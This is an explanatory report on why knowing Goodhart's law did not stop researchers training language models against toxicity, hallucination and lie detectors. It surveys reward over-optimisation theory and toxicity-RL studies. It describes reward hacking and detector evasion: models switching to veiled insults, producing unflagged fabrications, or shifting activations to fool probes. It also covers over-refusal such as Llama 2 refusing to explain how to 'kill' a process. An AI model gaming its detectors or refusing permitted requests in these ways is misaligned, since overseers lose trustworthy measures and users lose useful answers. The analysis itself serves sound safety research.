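# Why general awareness of Goodhart's law did not prevent training against detectors

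## Goodhart's law and what it means to train against a detector

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote it down in 1975 as a half-joke about monetary policy. Machine-learning researchers now quote it often because they train systems to raise or lower a number, and that number (the proxy) usually stands in for something harder to measure (the goal).

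One such number comes from a detector, which is any automatic tool that measures an unwanted property, such as a classifier that rates text for toxicity, a program that looks for invented facts, or a lie detector. Developers can run a detector on a language model to see how the model behaves. They can also train against it, which means using its score as a reward, a penalty or a preference label, so that the model changes in whatever way lowers the score. Anyone who knows Goodhart's law has a reason to expect evasion, where the score improves but the unwanted behaviour remains. Research groups have still trained against toxicity classifiers, hallucination detectors and lie detectors, often without writing down a prediction of evasion or including a check that could reveal it.

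### From the Bank of England to machine learning

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank soon asked him whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people in Britain would want to hold. In his career memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship seemed quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader total that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank used his result as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank credit and using interest rates instead. In 1972 and 1973, bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and his equation broke down within a couple of years after he estimated it.

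Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the problem to the banks, which now had reason to compete for deposits. They offered such good rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. The equation for M1 still worked. Goodhart noticed that similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever total the central bank preferred as an indicator. He made this point in a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as containing the first reference to the law.

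*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog and apparently Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, plays the remark down further, saying that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It also describes two ways in which a target spoils a measure. The people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities, who want to announce a success, may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation they notice. The second mechanism could also apply to researchers, since whoever trained a model to lower a score has some reason to be content when the score falls.

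Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, formulated a related rule at about the same time: the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell arguably came first. It adds that writers have interpreted Goodhart's law so widely that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and it divides the law into four categories.

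The popular wording came from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this as the version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) was about audit in British universities, and the sentence concerned examination performance, according to FORRT's open scholarship glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

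Goodhart's version, as Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for control purposes. It concerns a relationship between two quantities and is qualified by the word "tend", whereas Strathern's later version concerns a single measure and has no qualification. The older version is more useful for understanding training against a detector because it leads us to ask which regularity might collapse. Here, it is the link between a high detector score and the unwanted behaviour in the examples the developers used to build the detector.

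Machine-learning authors mostly quote Strathern's sentence and treat it as common knowledge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many cases in which a model earns high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure, and gives the sentence as a one-line explanation of the whole pattern. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls it "a famous adage" in its first sentence, then works out mathematically when it holds and when the goal improves anyway. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes Goodhart and then Strathern's sentence, but credits Strathern's sentence to Hoskin.

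Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, go further, arguing that in deep learning a measure is the target by definition, because training a neural network means adjusting its parameters until some cost function falls. This is correct, but if the law covers all of deep learning, and much of deep learning succeeds, then nobody can tell a sound experiment from an unsound one by citing it. Lambert similarly observes that training on human ratings made chatbots better to use, even though a proxy governed that training entirely.

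### The training loop

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and so to whole answers. Researchers who train a model by reinforcement learning call it the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. During training, the policy produces outputs, and each one receives a score, called the reward, that determines how the policy changes.

In a round of training against a toxicity classifier, the model typically writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. The classifier scores each answer, for example by estimating the probability that it is toxic, and the training code converts the score into a reward, such as 1 minus that probability. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. This repeats with new batches for thousands of rounds. The algorithm has no information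 about why an answer received a high reward, so it reinforces an insult that the classifier missed as much as a civil answer with the same score.

Developers usually add a brake. In the notation that Wang and colleagues use, more or less, the policy π should maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward and π_ref a copy of the model from before the training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: take the answers that the new policy writes, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is now than it was at the start. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its price. With a large β the model stays close to its old self, and with a small β it can go a long way in search of reward.

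Preference training can have a similar effect. It requires pairs of answers with the better one labelled, rather than a score for each answer, and a detector can supply the labels. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known method, then adjusts the model to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The labels may come from people or from another model. Wang and colleagues point out that when a model does the labelling, the training signal has the same blind spots as that model. A detector trained on human labels adds its own errors to those of the people who labelled the data.

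Most detectors take text as their input, but a probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers might build one by collecting activations while a model gives true answers and while it gives false ones, then fitting the classifier to tell the two sets apart. Probes are appealing because a lie may be detectable in the activations even when the wording gives no sign of it. A probe outputs a score, as other detectors do, so developers can use it as a reward too.

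Training a model against a detector is quite different from only monitoring its outputs with one. Lambert mentions that chat applications now run separate safety filters, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, over prompts and responses. Such a filter will miss some harmful answers, and users may look for the gaps, but its mistakes do not change the model, which keeps writing harmful answers at the same rate. If the detector's score is instead used as a reward, each missed harmful answer reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

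Some uses of a detector fall in between. A developer can have the model write several answers and show the user only the one that scores best. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it still selects for the detector's mistakes, though less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Lambert notes that it moves the output a much shorter distance from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Choosing among several finished models by their detector scores is also a form of selection.

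### What can come out of it

Invented figures show how different results can arise in a single run. Take a model that gives four kinds of answer to hostile comments, and a detector that catches open insults, misses veiled ones, and wrongly flags civil replies that quote an abusive word in order to object to it. For the objective above, the ideal end point has a known form: multiply each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescale so that everything sums to one. With β at 0.2 this gives:

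| Kind of answer | Detector score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | 0.9 | 30% | 0.9% |
| Veiled insult | 0.1 | 10% | 16.5% |
| Plain civil reply | 0.1 | 50% | 82.3% |
| Civil reply quoting an abusive word | 0.9 | 10% | 0.3% |

As measured by the detector, the share of bad answers has dropped from 40% to about 1%, but the true share of insults has dropped from 40% to about 17%. That is a real improvement, and a developer might reasonably be pleased with it. However, veiled insults have become more common, which is evasion through the text. The model has also almost stopped giving a harmless kind of answer that the detector mistakes for a harmful one, which is over-suppression.

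The ratio of veiled insults to plain civil replies is one to five both before and after training, because the detector gives them the same score and training therefore favours neither. If veiled insults scored 0.05 instead of 0.1, they would make up about 20% of answers after training with the same β, and about 97% with β at 0.01. A small detector error that hardly matters when the detector is only used for monitoring can dominate the result of training if the optimisation is strong enough.

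A well-known problem similar to over-suppression appeared in 2023, when users found that the Llama 2 chat models would refuse to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer, apparently because of the word "kill". Lambert, who reproduces the exchange, warns against blaming the training method for it. The developers' data guidelines and the deployment settings both contributed. The case therefore doesn't prove what happens when a detector is used as a reward, but it shows what this kind of failure looks like to a user. Researchers have since built benchmarks to measure it.

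When the detector is a probe, the model can also evade it by changing its internal activations. The model still gives the same false answer in the same words, but its activations shift until the probe no longer classifies the answer as a lie. Because the text is the same, discovering the evasion requires checking the answers against the facts without relying on the probe.

### Knowing the law and changing the experiment

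People who knew Goodhart's law trained against detectors without guarding against evasion partly because being able to quote the law is different from being able to predict what will go wrong in a particular set-up. That prediction requires knowledge of the set-up. To foresee the trouble of 1972, Goodhart would have needed to work out how banks would compete for deposits once the controls were gone, which he could not have done from the law alone. Similarly, a researcher with a toxicity classifier would have to identify which toxic sentences it misses and whether the model is likely to produce them.

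A researcher can predict evasion quite accurately and still not change the training design. Changing it may mean paying people to read outputs, keeping one detector out of the training, stopping early, or no longer using the detector as a reward.

The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks. Some authors did foresee evasion and designed around it, and some training against detectors worked. Authors may also have foreseen more than they wrote in their papers. Four questions about each study help distinguish these cases.

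1. **Did the authors name the risk?** If they did, ignorance of the principle cannot explain whatever followed. If they did not, they may have been unaware of it or may have thought it too obvious to print.
2. **Did they predict evasion in concrete terms?** "The classifier is imperfect" fits any outcome. "The model will replace slurs with coded terms" can turn out false, and it tells the experimenter what to count.
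3. **Did they have an independent measure?** This means a judgement of the unwanted behaviour that relies neither on the training detector nor on its labels. Thomas and Uminsky recount a case from English hospitals, which had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Officially 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% said so when surveyed. A held-out detector, one that the developers keep out of training and use only for checking, is a weaker substitute. Lambert describes an experiment of 2022 in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and built one reward model for training and another for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. That check caught over-optimisation of one particular reward model. It could not have caught a mistake that ran through the whole set of preferences,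 because both halves would have shared it.
4. **What did the measure show?** It may show that the behaviour improved as much as the score did, in which case the expected evasion did not happen in that experiment. It may also show a partial gain, like the fall from 40% to 17% in the invented example. Where a study has no independent measure, a better detector score is compatible with success and with evasion, and the authors' confidence in either does not settle it.

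## What the law predicts about a particular experiment

A research group about to train a model against a detector could predict little about the run from Strathern's sentence. The sentence doesn't specify how much of the improvement in the score will be real, or when evasion will begin, which could be in the first hundred training steps or so late that the run ends first. It also doesn't specify how the measure will stop being good. The goal may keep improving while the score tracks it less and less well, or the goal may stall or get worse.

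Even a decline in the goal is far from certain when a proxy is optimised. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often one occurs in small simulated worlds, mostly grids and trees that an agent moves through. They gave each world a true reward and ten proxies that resembled it to varying degrees, then optimised each proxy harder and harder. The true reward ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they drew the worlds and proxies, so it can't be applied to language models, but the result is still a reason not to treat the law as a forecast.

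Their explanation is geometric. Every policy in such a world corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and every reward to a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, and then it has to move along the surface. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, both rise at first, but the true reward may start to fall as the point moves along the surface. Whether it does depends on the angle between the two rewards and on the shape of the solid. The team used this to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. But measuring the angle exactly requires knowing the true reward, and a developer who knew it would have little use for a proxy.

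### When the error is only noise

The simplest formal version treats the proxy as the goal plus random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, write X for the goal, Z for the noise and X̂ = X + Z for the proxy. If we pick an output whose proxy score is x̂, the goal we should expect from it is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

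where E is an average and Var a variance. An output can earn a high score because it is good or because the noise happened to favour it, and the fraction at the end divides the credit in proportion to how much each of these varies. Take a goal with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise with mean 0 and variance 4, which makes for a poor proxy. The fraction is then one fifth. An output that scores 5 has an expected goal of 1, and an output that scores 10 has an expected goal of 2. The score overstates the quality badly, and the overstatement grows, but the goal never turns down, because the fraction stays positive however large the noise is.

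In this model, training harder on a bad proxy is inefficient but does no harm. This result assumes that the noise is independent of the goal, that the goal follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the noise either is normal too or stays within a very narrow range, in which case the formula holds approximately. Gao and colleagues saw the goal fall in their experiments and concluded that something other than this kind of noise must have caused the fall.

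Detectors break the independence assumption. A toxicity classifier that misses veiled insults will miss them consistently, always scoring them as less toxic than they are.

### When large errors are common

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, still model the score as the sum of goal and error, but they vary the distribution of the error. They study what happens to the goal among the highest-scoring candidates as that group shrinks. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Normally distributed errors have a light tail, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Errors that follow a power law have a heavy tail, so enormous ones occasionally occur, as enormous fortunes do in the distribution of wealth.

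When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal in the top group fades to zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the goal improves up to a point and then levels off, however high the score gets. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless. If the error follows a power law instead, the average goal rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been without selection. They call this the strong Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is harmful.

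The drop comes from a peculiarity of power laws. When a candidate needs an error of at least x to pass the threshold and gets one, that error exceeds x on average by an amount proportional to x. Poor candidates need the largest errors to pass, so the few that pass do so by the widest margins and rank highest.

How narrowly a developer can safely select on a score depends strongly on the tail of its error distribution. Suppose the score correlates with the goal at 0.99. If the errors are normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule allows selection as narrow as the top one in 50 billion before the correlation breaks down. If the errors are heavy-tailed, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% can already be counter-productive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The correlation is the same in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell which one they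 face. A heavy tail in the errors is also harmless if the goal's own tail is heavier, because most of the highest scores then belong to outputs that really are exceptional.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail to remove the danger. Suppose the chance that the original model writes an answer with reward above t is 1/t². A policy that writes answers with reward above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.08 nats (a nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural). A policy that writes answers with reward above a million needs to do so only one time in 100,000 for the same gain, and its KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Average reward can therefore rise by any amount with almost no penalty, while nearly all the policy's answers, and so its usefulness, stay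 the same.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the KL penalty makes the best policy as useful as one wants, provided the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed on the whole. They also searched for strings of tokens with extremely high reward. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised average reward by about 0.02.

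Kwa and colleagues' proof of catastrophe also fails for bounded rewards. This is partly reassuring for training against detectors, since many output a probability between 0 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues saw performance on the goal fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. They think the most likely reason is that the errors depended on quality. In a simple example, the errors are normally distributed, average zero at every level of quality, and occur only on middling answers. Extreme selection then picks middling answers, because they are the only ones whose scores error can raise.

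El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case of dependence between goal and error. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but very large errors are most common where the goal is lowest, so selection drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependence more systematically. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the goal whatever their covariance. In their heavy-tailed example, low-quality outputs have the largest errors and selection drives the goal to its minimum, and a *lighter* tail makes it fall faster. Raising the selection threshold tenfold cuts the expected goal about a hundredfold with a tail parameter of 3, and about a thousandfold with a parameter of 4. Checking whether the errors are heavy-tailed is therefore not a safe rule either.

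To use any of these theorems, a researcher has to know how the detector errs on outputs that the model rarely or never wrote before training. A test set drawn from the model's ordinary outputs contains few such outputs.

### The scaling experiment of 2022

The other way to get numbers is to measure them, as Gao and colleagues did in most of their paper. Tracking the goal through a whole training run takes many judgements, and human labels were too expensive, so they used a model instead. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work, and its scores defined the goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score separately,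 using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which keeps only the top-scoring of n answers.

The gold score typically rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

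Gao and colleagues attribute part of the α term to noise and most of the β term to the proxy's failures on text unlike its training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and continue to score longer answers higher after length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

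"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" includes a concrete prediction. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000. This prediction was possible only because the gold score had already been measured along the first part of the curve. A group with a new detector and no gold measure has neither of the formula's two constants, and without them the formula is compatible with a peak almost anywhere.

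Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would have. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given distance. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings, and they switched the penalty off for all their other reinforcement-learning runs.

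The whole experiment has two limits. The gold model defined the goal, so the experiment could not reveal where that model failed to reflect what people want. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### What later experiments changed

The basic shape also appears outside the original set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in direct preference optimisation and two related methods, for models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. None of the three methods uses a separate reward model, so omitting one does not eliminate the problem.

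Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for how the amount of proxy training data affects the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. While K is small, the gain grows with √K, as in Gao and colleagues' 2022 results. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation adds risk without increasing the achievable gain. Adding data helps little, since √log M is only about 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

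They tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It fitted well, but for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted ready-made answers and did not train a policy, so the law has yet to be tested in the kind of training this report is about.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings from the gold model. Even within a single judge's training, a snapshot with 79.2% accuracy was better for training policies than a later one with 82.3%.

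Two findings by Raychev and colleagues fit poorly with the 2022 results. Gao and colleagues had found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. With the reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier, with an 8-billion-parameter policy peaking at around step 130, a 4-billion one at around step 320, and smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the run. Steps and KL divergence measure different things, so this is more a tension than a contradiction. They also found that cutting the regularisation coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, which weakens the pull towards the starting policy, raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to about 1,100.

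The results call for caution because the two kinds of judge differed in their training as well as in whether they reasoned, and because the gold model was itself a bare-verdict judge. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, the bare-verdict side won only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated bare-verdict policy had the same opening line. A human reader might not have called that policy a peak, and the repetition suggests that it may have been exploiting the gold model too.

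### A worked example: fabricated answers

Theory and experiment disagree about the KL penalty, which can help, hinder or have no effect. A small invented example shows how one detector can produce many different results.

A model answers factual questions. At the start, 78% of its answers are honest, 20% contain a fabrication that the detector flags, and 2% contain a fabrication that it misses. The detector never flags an honest answer and catches ten out of eleven fabrications, so it looks very good on a test set. Each flag lowers the reward by 2 points. The ideal end point of training follows the same e^(reward/β) rule as in the insults example, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, though real training only approximates it.

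Suppose first that fabrication adds no reward of its own and β is 0.25. Honest answers and missed fabrications both have a reward of 0, so their probabilities are multiplied by 1. Flagged fabrications have a reward of −2, so theirs are multiplied by e^(−8), or about 0.0003. This leaves a probability of about 0.78 for honest answers and 0.02 for fabrications. After rescaling these to sum to 1, about 2.5% of answers contain a fabrication, down from 22%.

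Suppose that a fabrication earns 1 point, perhaps because another part of the reward favours confident, specific answers over admissions of ignorance. A flagged fabrication then nets −1, and such answers still nearly disappear. A missed fabrication nets +1, which multiplies its probability by e^4, or about 55. Missed fabrications started at 2% of answers, so their weight rises to 1.09, against 0.78 for honest answers. After rescaling, about 58% of answers contain a fabrication, and the detector flags only 0.2% of all answers.

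| Reward for fabricating | β | Honest | Fabricated, flagged | Fabricated, missed | All fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 78% | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 97.5% | 0.01% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 94.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 41.6% | 0.2% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 8.1% | 6.0% | 14.1% |

Goodhart's law holds equally in both runs with β at 0.25. The detector used to catch 91% of fabrications, and after either run it catches about one in 300, so it is no longer a good measure. But one run almost stopped the model from fabricating, while the other made it fabricate in most of its answers. Someone who predicted that the detector would stop being a good measure would have been right about both runs, but could not have used that prediction to decide which run to stop.

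The outcome depends on how much the bad behaviour is rewarded, how much of it the detector misses at the start, and how strong the KL penalty is. When fabrication is rewarded, raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.25 to 1 cuts it from 58% to 14%, because the stronger penalty holds the policy back from exploiting the cases the detector misses. But when fabrication isn't rewarded, the same change raises it from 2.5% to 5.7%, because the policy is slower to improve.

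A better detector helps, but only up to a point. If it initially missed 0.2% of answers instead of 2%, fabrication in the bad run would end at about 13%, but if β were also lowered to 0.1, it would still end at 98%. Raising the penalty for a flag from 2 points to 20 hardly helps. It leaves fabrication at 58%, because the penalty doesn't apply to answers the detector misses.

The developers also can't use the flags to tell the two runs apart, because flags have almost disappeared in both. They would have to check unflagged answers against the facts. Fabrications appear in 2.5% of unflagged answers in the run where fabrication isn't rewarded, the same share as before training, and in 58% in the run where it is. Checking twenty answers would usually be enough, since they would contain about one fabrication or none in the first run and about twelve in the second.

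## Toxicity classifiers used as rewards

Researchers who want a less toxic language model can use an existing detector. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text from 0 to 1 as an estimate of the probability that it is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. A standard test, RealToxicityPrompts, contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. A model continues each opening 20 or 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. The "probability of toxicity" is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. A research group can therefore train against one classifier, test with another and publish the result without anyone reading the model's output.

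### A classifier as the reward and a classifier as the judge

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal and Schmitt, 2022) describes a method called Reinforce-Detoxify. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters continues an opening by up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A classifier built on BERT, a model that reads text rather than writing it, scores the continuation. The algorithm then makes the continuation more likely if it scores better than the one the model would write by always picking the most likely next token. Faal and Schmitt trained the classifier on Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million online comments that people rated for toxicity.

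They specifically warned that a model trained against a toxicity classifier may learn to avoid mentioning Muslims, Jews or Black people, because such classifiers often flag harmless comments that mention these groups. To reduce this bias, they also trained the classifier to recognise which groups a comment mentions. They only hinted at evasion, writing that the KL penalty keeps the model's outputs from becoming too different from the text the classifier saw in training. They didn't describe what the model might write if the penalty failed, and the penalty was loose. They adjusted it towards a divergence of 18 nats, which over a 20-token continuation lets the typical token be about two and a half times as probable as under the original model.

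On toxic openings, the measured probability of toxicity fell from 0.70 to 0.04, compared with 0.45 for the best rival method. On non-toxic openings, it fell from 0.23 to 0.005.

Faal and Schmitt evaluated their results with Perspective, so a trick that fooled only the BERT classifier would probably have shown up. But Perspective, though held out from training, is not an independent measure. Jigsaw, which built Perspective, also published the comments that Faal and Schmitt used for training. Hanu's model card *unbiased-toxic-roberta* describes another classifier trained on Civil Comments, and the annotators' definition of "toxic" it gives is almost the same as Perspective's. An insult too subtle for the BERT classifier may well be too subtle for Perspective, and Faal and Schmitt used no human raters who could have noticed it.

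Their test for bias had a similar gap. They gave the model openings about women, men, ethnic groups and religions, and found low toxicity scores for all of them, but a model that had learned to change the subject would also have passed. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a text is unlike ordinary writing. It stayed near its old level for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 for openings about religion. Over-suppression could have caused that rise, but perplexity alone can't show whether it did.

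The same design also spread through teaching material. *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a tutorial from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, uses the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO to train models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. The reward comes from a hate-speech classifier published by Facebook. Fernando (2023) applied the same method to a summarization model in *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries*.

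Hugging Face tried several forms of reward and chose the classifier's raw output for the label "neutral", before its conversion into a probability, because training went more smoothly with it. Unlike a probability, which can't exceed 1, the raw output has no built-in ceiling, so this choice gave up a safeguard. Kwa and colleagues' proof of catastrophe can apply only to a reward that is unbounded and heavy-tailed.

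For the test, Hugging Face used toxic prompts from another dataset and the toxicity metric in its own evaluation library. According to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, that metric's default classifier is the same one that supplied the reward. The tutorial doesn't specify a different one. If Hugging Face kept the default, the same classifier supplied the reward and scored the test, so training would be expected to lower the score whether or not the text improved. The mean score fell from 0.19 to 0.09 for a model of 2.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.17 to 0.15 for the largest model. With 400 samples and a standard deviation of about 0.3, chance could easily produce the second drop.

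Near the end of the tutorial, Hugging Face mentions known biases in toxicity classifiers and advises comparing the fairness and diversity of the models' outputs before anyone uses the models. It doesn't mention evasion. A few lines later it invites readers to download the model and "use it out of the box".

Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did mention evasion. They trained a small chatbot, BlenderBot, against three detectors combined: Perspective for open abuse, a second classifier for veiled abuse, and one of their own for replies that are toxic only in context, such as agreeing with a hateful remark. They had good reason to combine detectors, because Perspective was right 91% of the time on a balanced sample of comments from a Jigsaw dataset but only 62% of the time on a balanced sample of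 subtly hateful statements, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher with these two figures could predict that a model would evade Perspective by replacing open insults with veiled ones. The figures also weaken any result, including Faal and Schmitt's, that relies only on Perspective to measure toxicity.

A reply received a reward of −1 if the combined classifiers labeled it toxic and +1 otherwise. The share of toxic replies fell from 24% to 5%, but Villate-Castillo and colleagues don't name any measure of toxicity other than the reward. In discussing limitations, they warn that the model could learn to outperform the classifiers, possibly by producing unclear or nonsensical text.

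After 10 to 20 rounds of training, the chatbot began to respond less to what the user had written and to fall back on a stock reply, saying it wasn't sure what the user was talking about and asking what they meant. Villate-Castillo and colleagues call this overfitting. It is related to evasion but isn't evasion in the sense used here, because the stock reply isn't toxic. The reply safely earns +1 in answer to anything, but it makes the conversation useless. The automatic scores for coherence and grammar didn't reflect the problem and rose slightly in these experiments.

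### What human raters found in 2021

A DeepMind team had already compared automatic scores with human judgement, for related methods. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, started from a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They did not use a detector's score as a reward. Instead they intervened before, during and after the writing of the text:

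- **Filtering the training data.** They removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- **Steering.** A small classifier reads the model's internal activations while it writes, and the method, called PPLM, nudges them towards text that this classifier considers less toxic.
- **Filtering the output.** The model writes up to four continuations, and a separate BERT classifier accepts the first that scores below 0.01, or failing that the lowest-scoring one.

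The automatic scores fell with each method and fell furthest with all of them together:

| Intervention | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All of these | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These are probabilities of toxicity as Perspective measures them. In a summary on DeepMind's website, Welbl and colleagues wrote that the zero suggested they had "exhausted this metric".

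They then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. They oversampled texts with high Perspective scores, which were otherwise too rare to study, and weighted the results to correct for this. On average, human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's scores, so the interventions had made the model less toxic. Widespread evasion of the classifier would have produced low scores on texts that people still found toxic.

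As the interventions became stronger, the raters judged a smaller share of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be toxic, until most were false alarms. For the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

A detector can lose its value in this way without any change in how it works. Suppose a detector flags 110 of a model's texts, of which 100 are toxic and 10 are harmless, so 91% of the flags are correct. If an intervention removes 98 of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, only 2 of the 12 remaining flags are correct. Goodhart's original version of the law describes this well, because the regularity that linked a high score to toxic text has collapsed. But it collapsed because most of the toxic text was gone, and someone who looked only at the collapse might conclude that the intervention had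 failed.

Perspective's scores were also misleading about dialect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and found that Perspective's probability of toxicity was higher for continuations of tweets in African-American English than for continuations of tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. This was true both before the strictest data filter was applied (0.72 against 0.59) and after (0.22 against 0.14). Human raters, who saw 100 samples per setting, found no clear difference between the dialects in either case.

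### The harmless text that disappeared

The interventions had a drawback that toxicity ratings could not show. Welbl and colleagues found it by measuring the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. A model with a high loss on some kind of text is bad at predicting that text, and so presumably bad at writing it.

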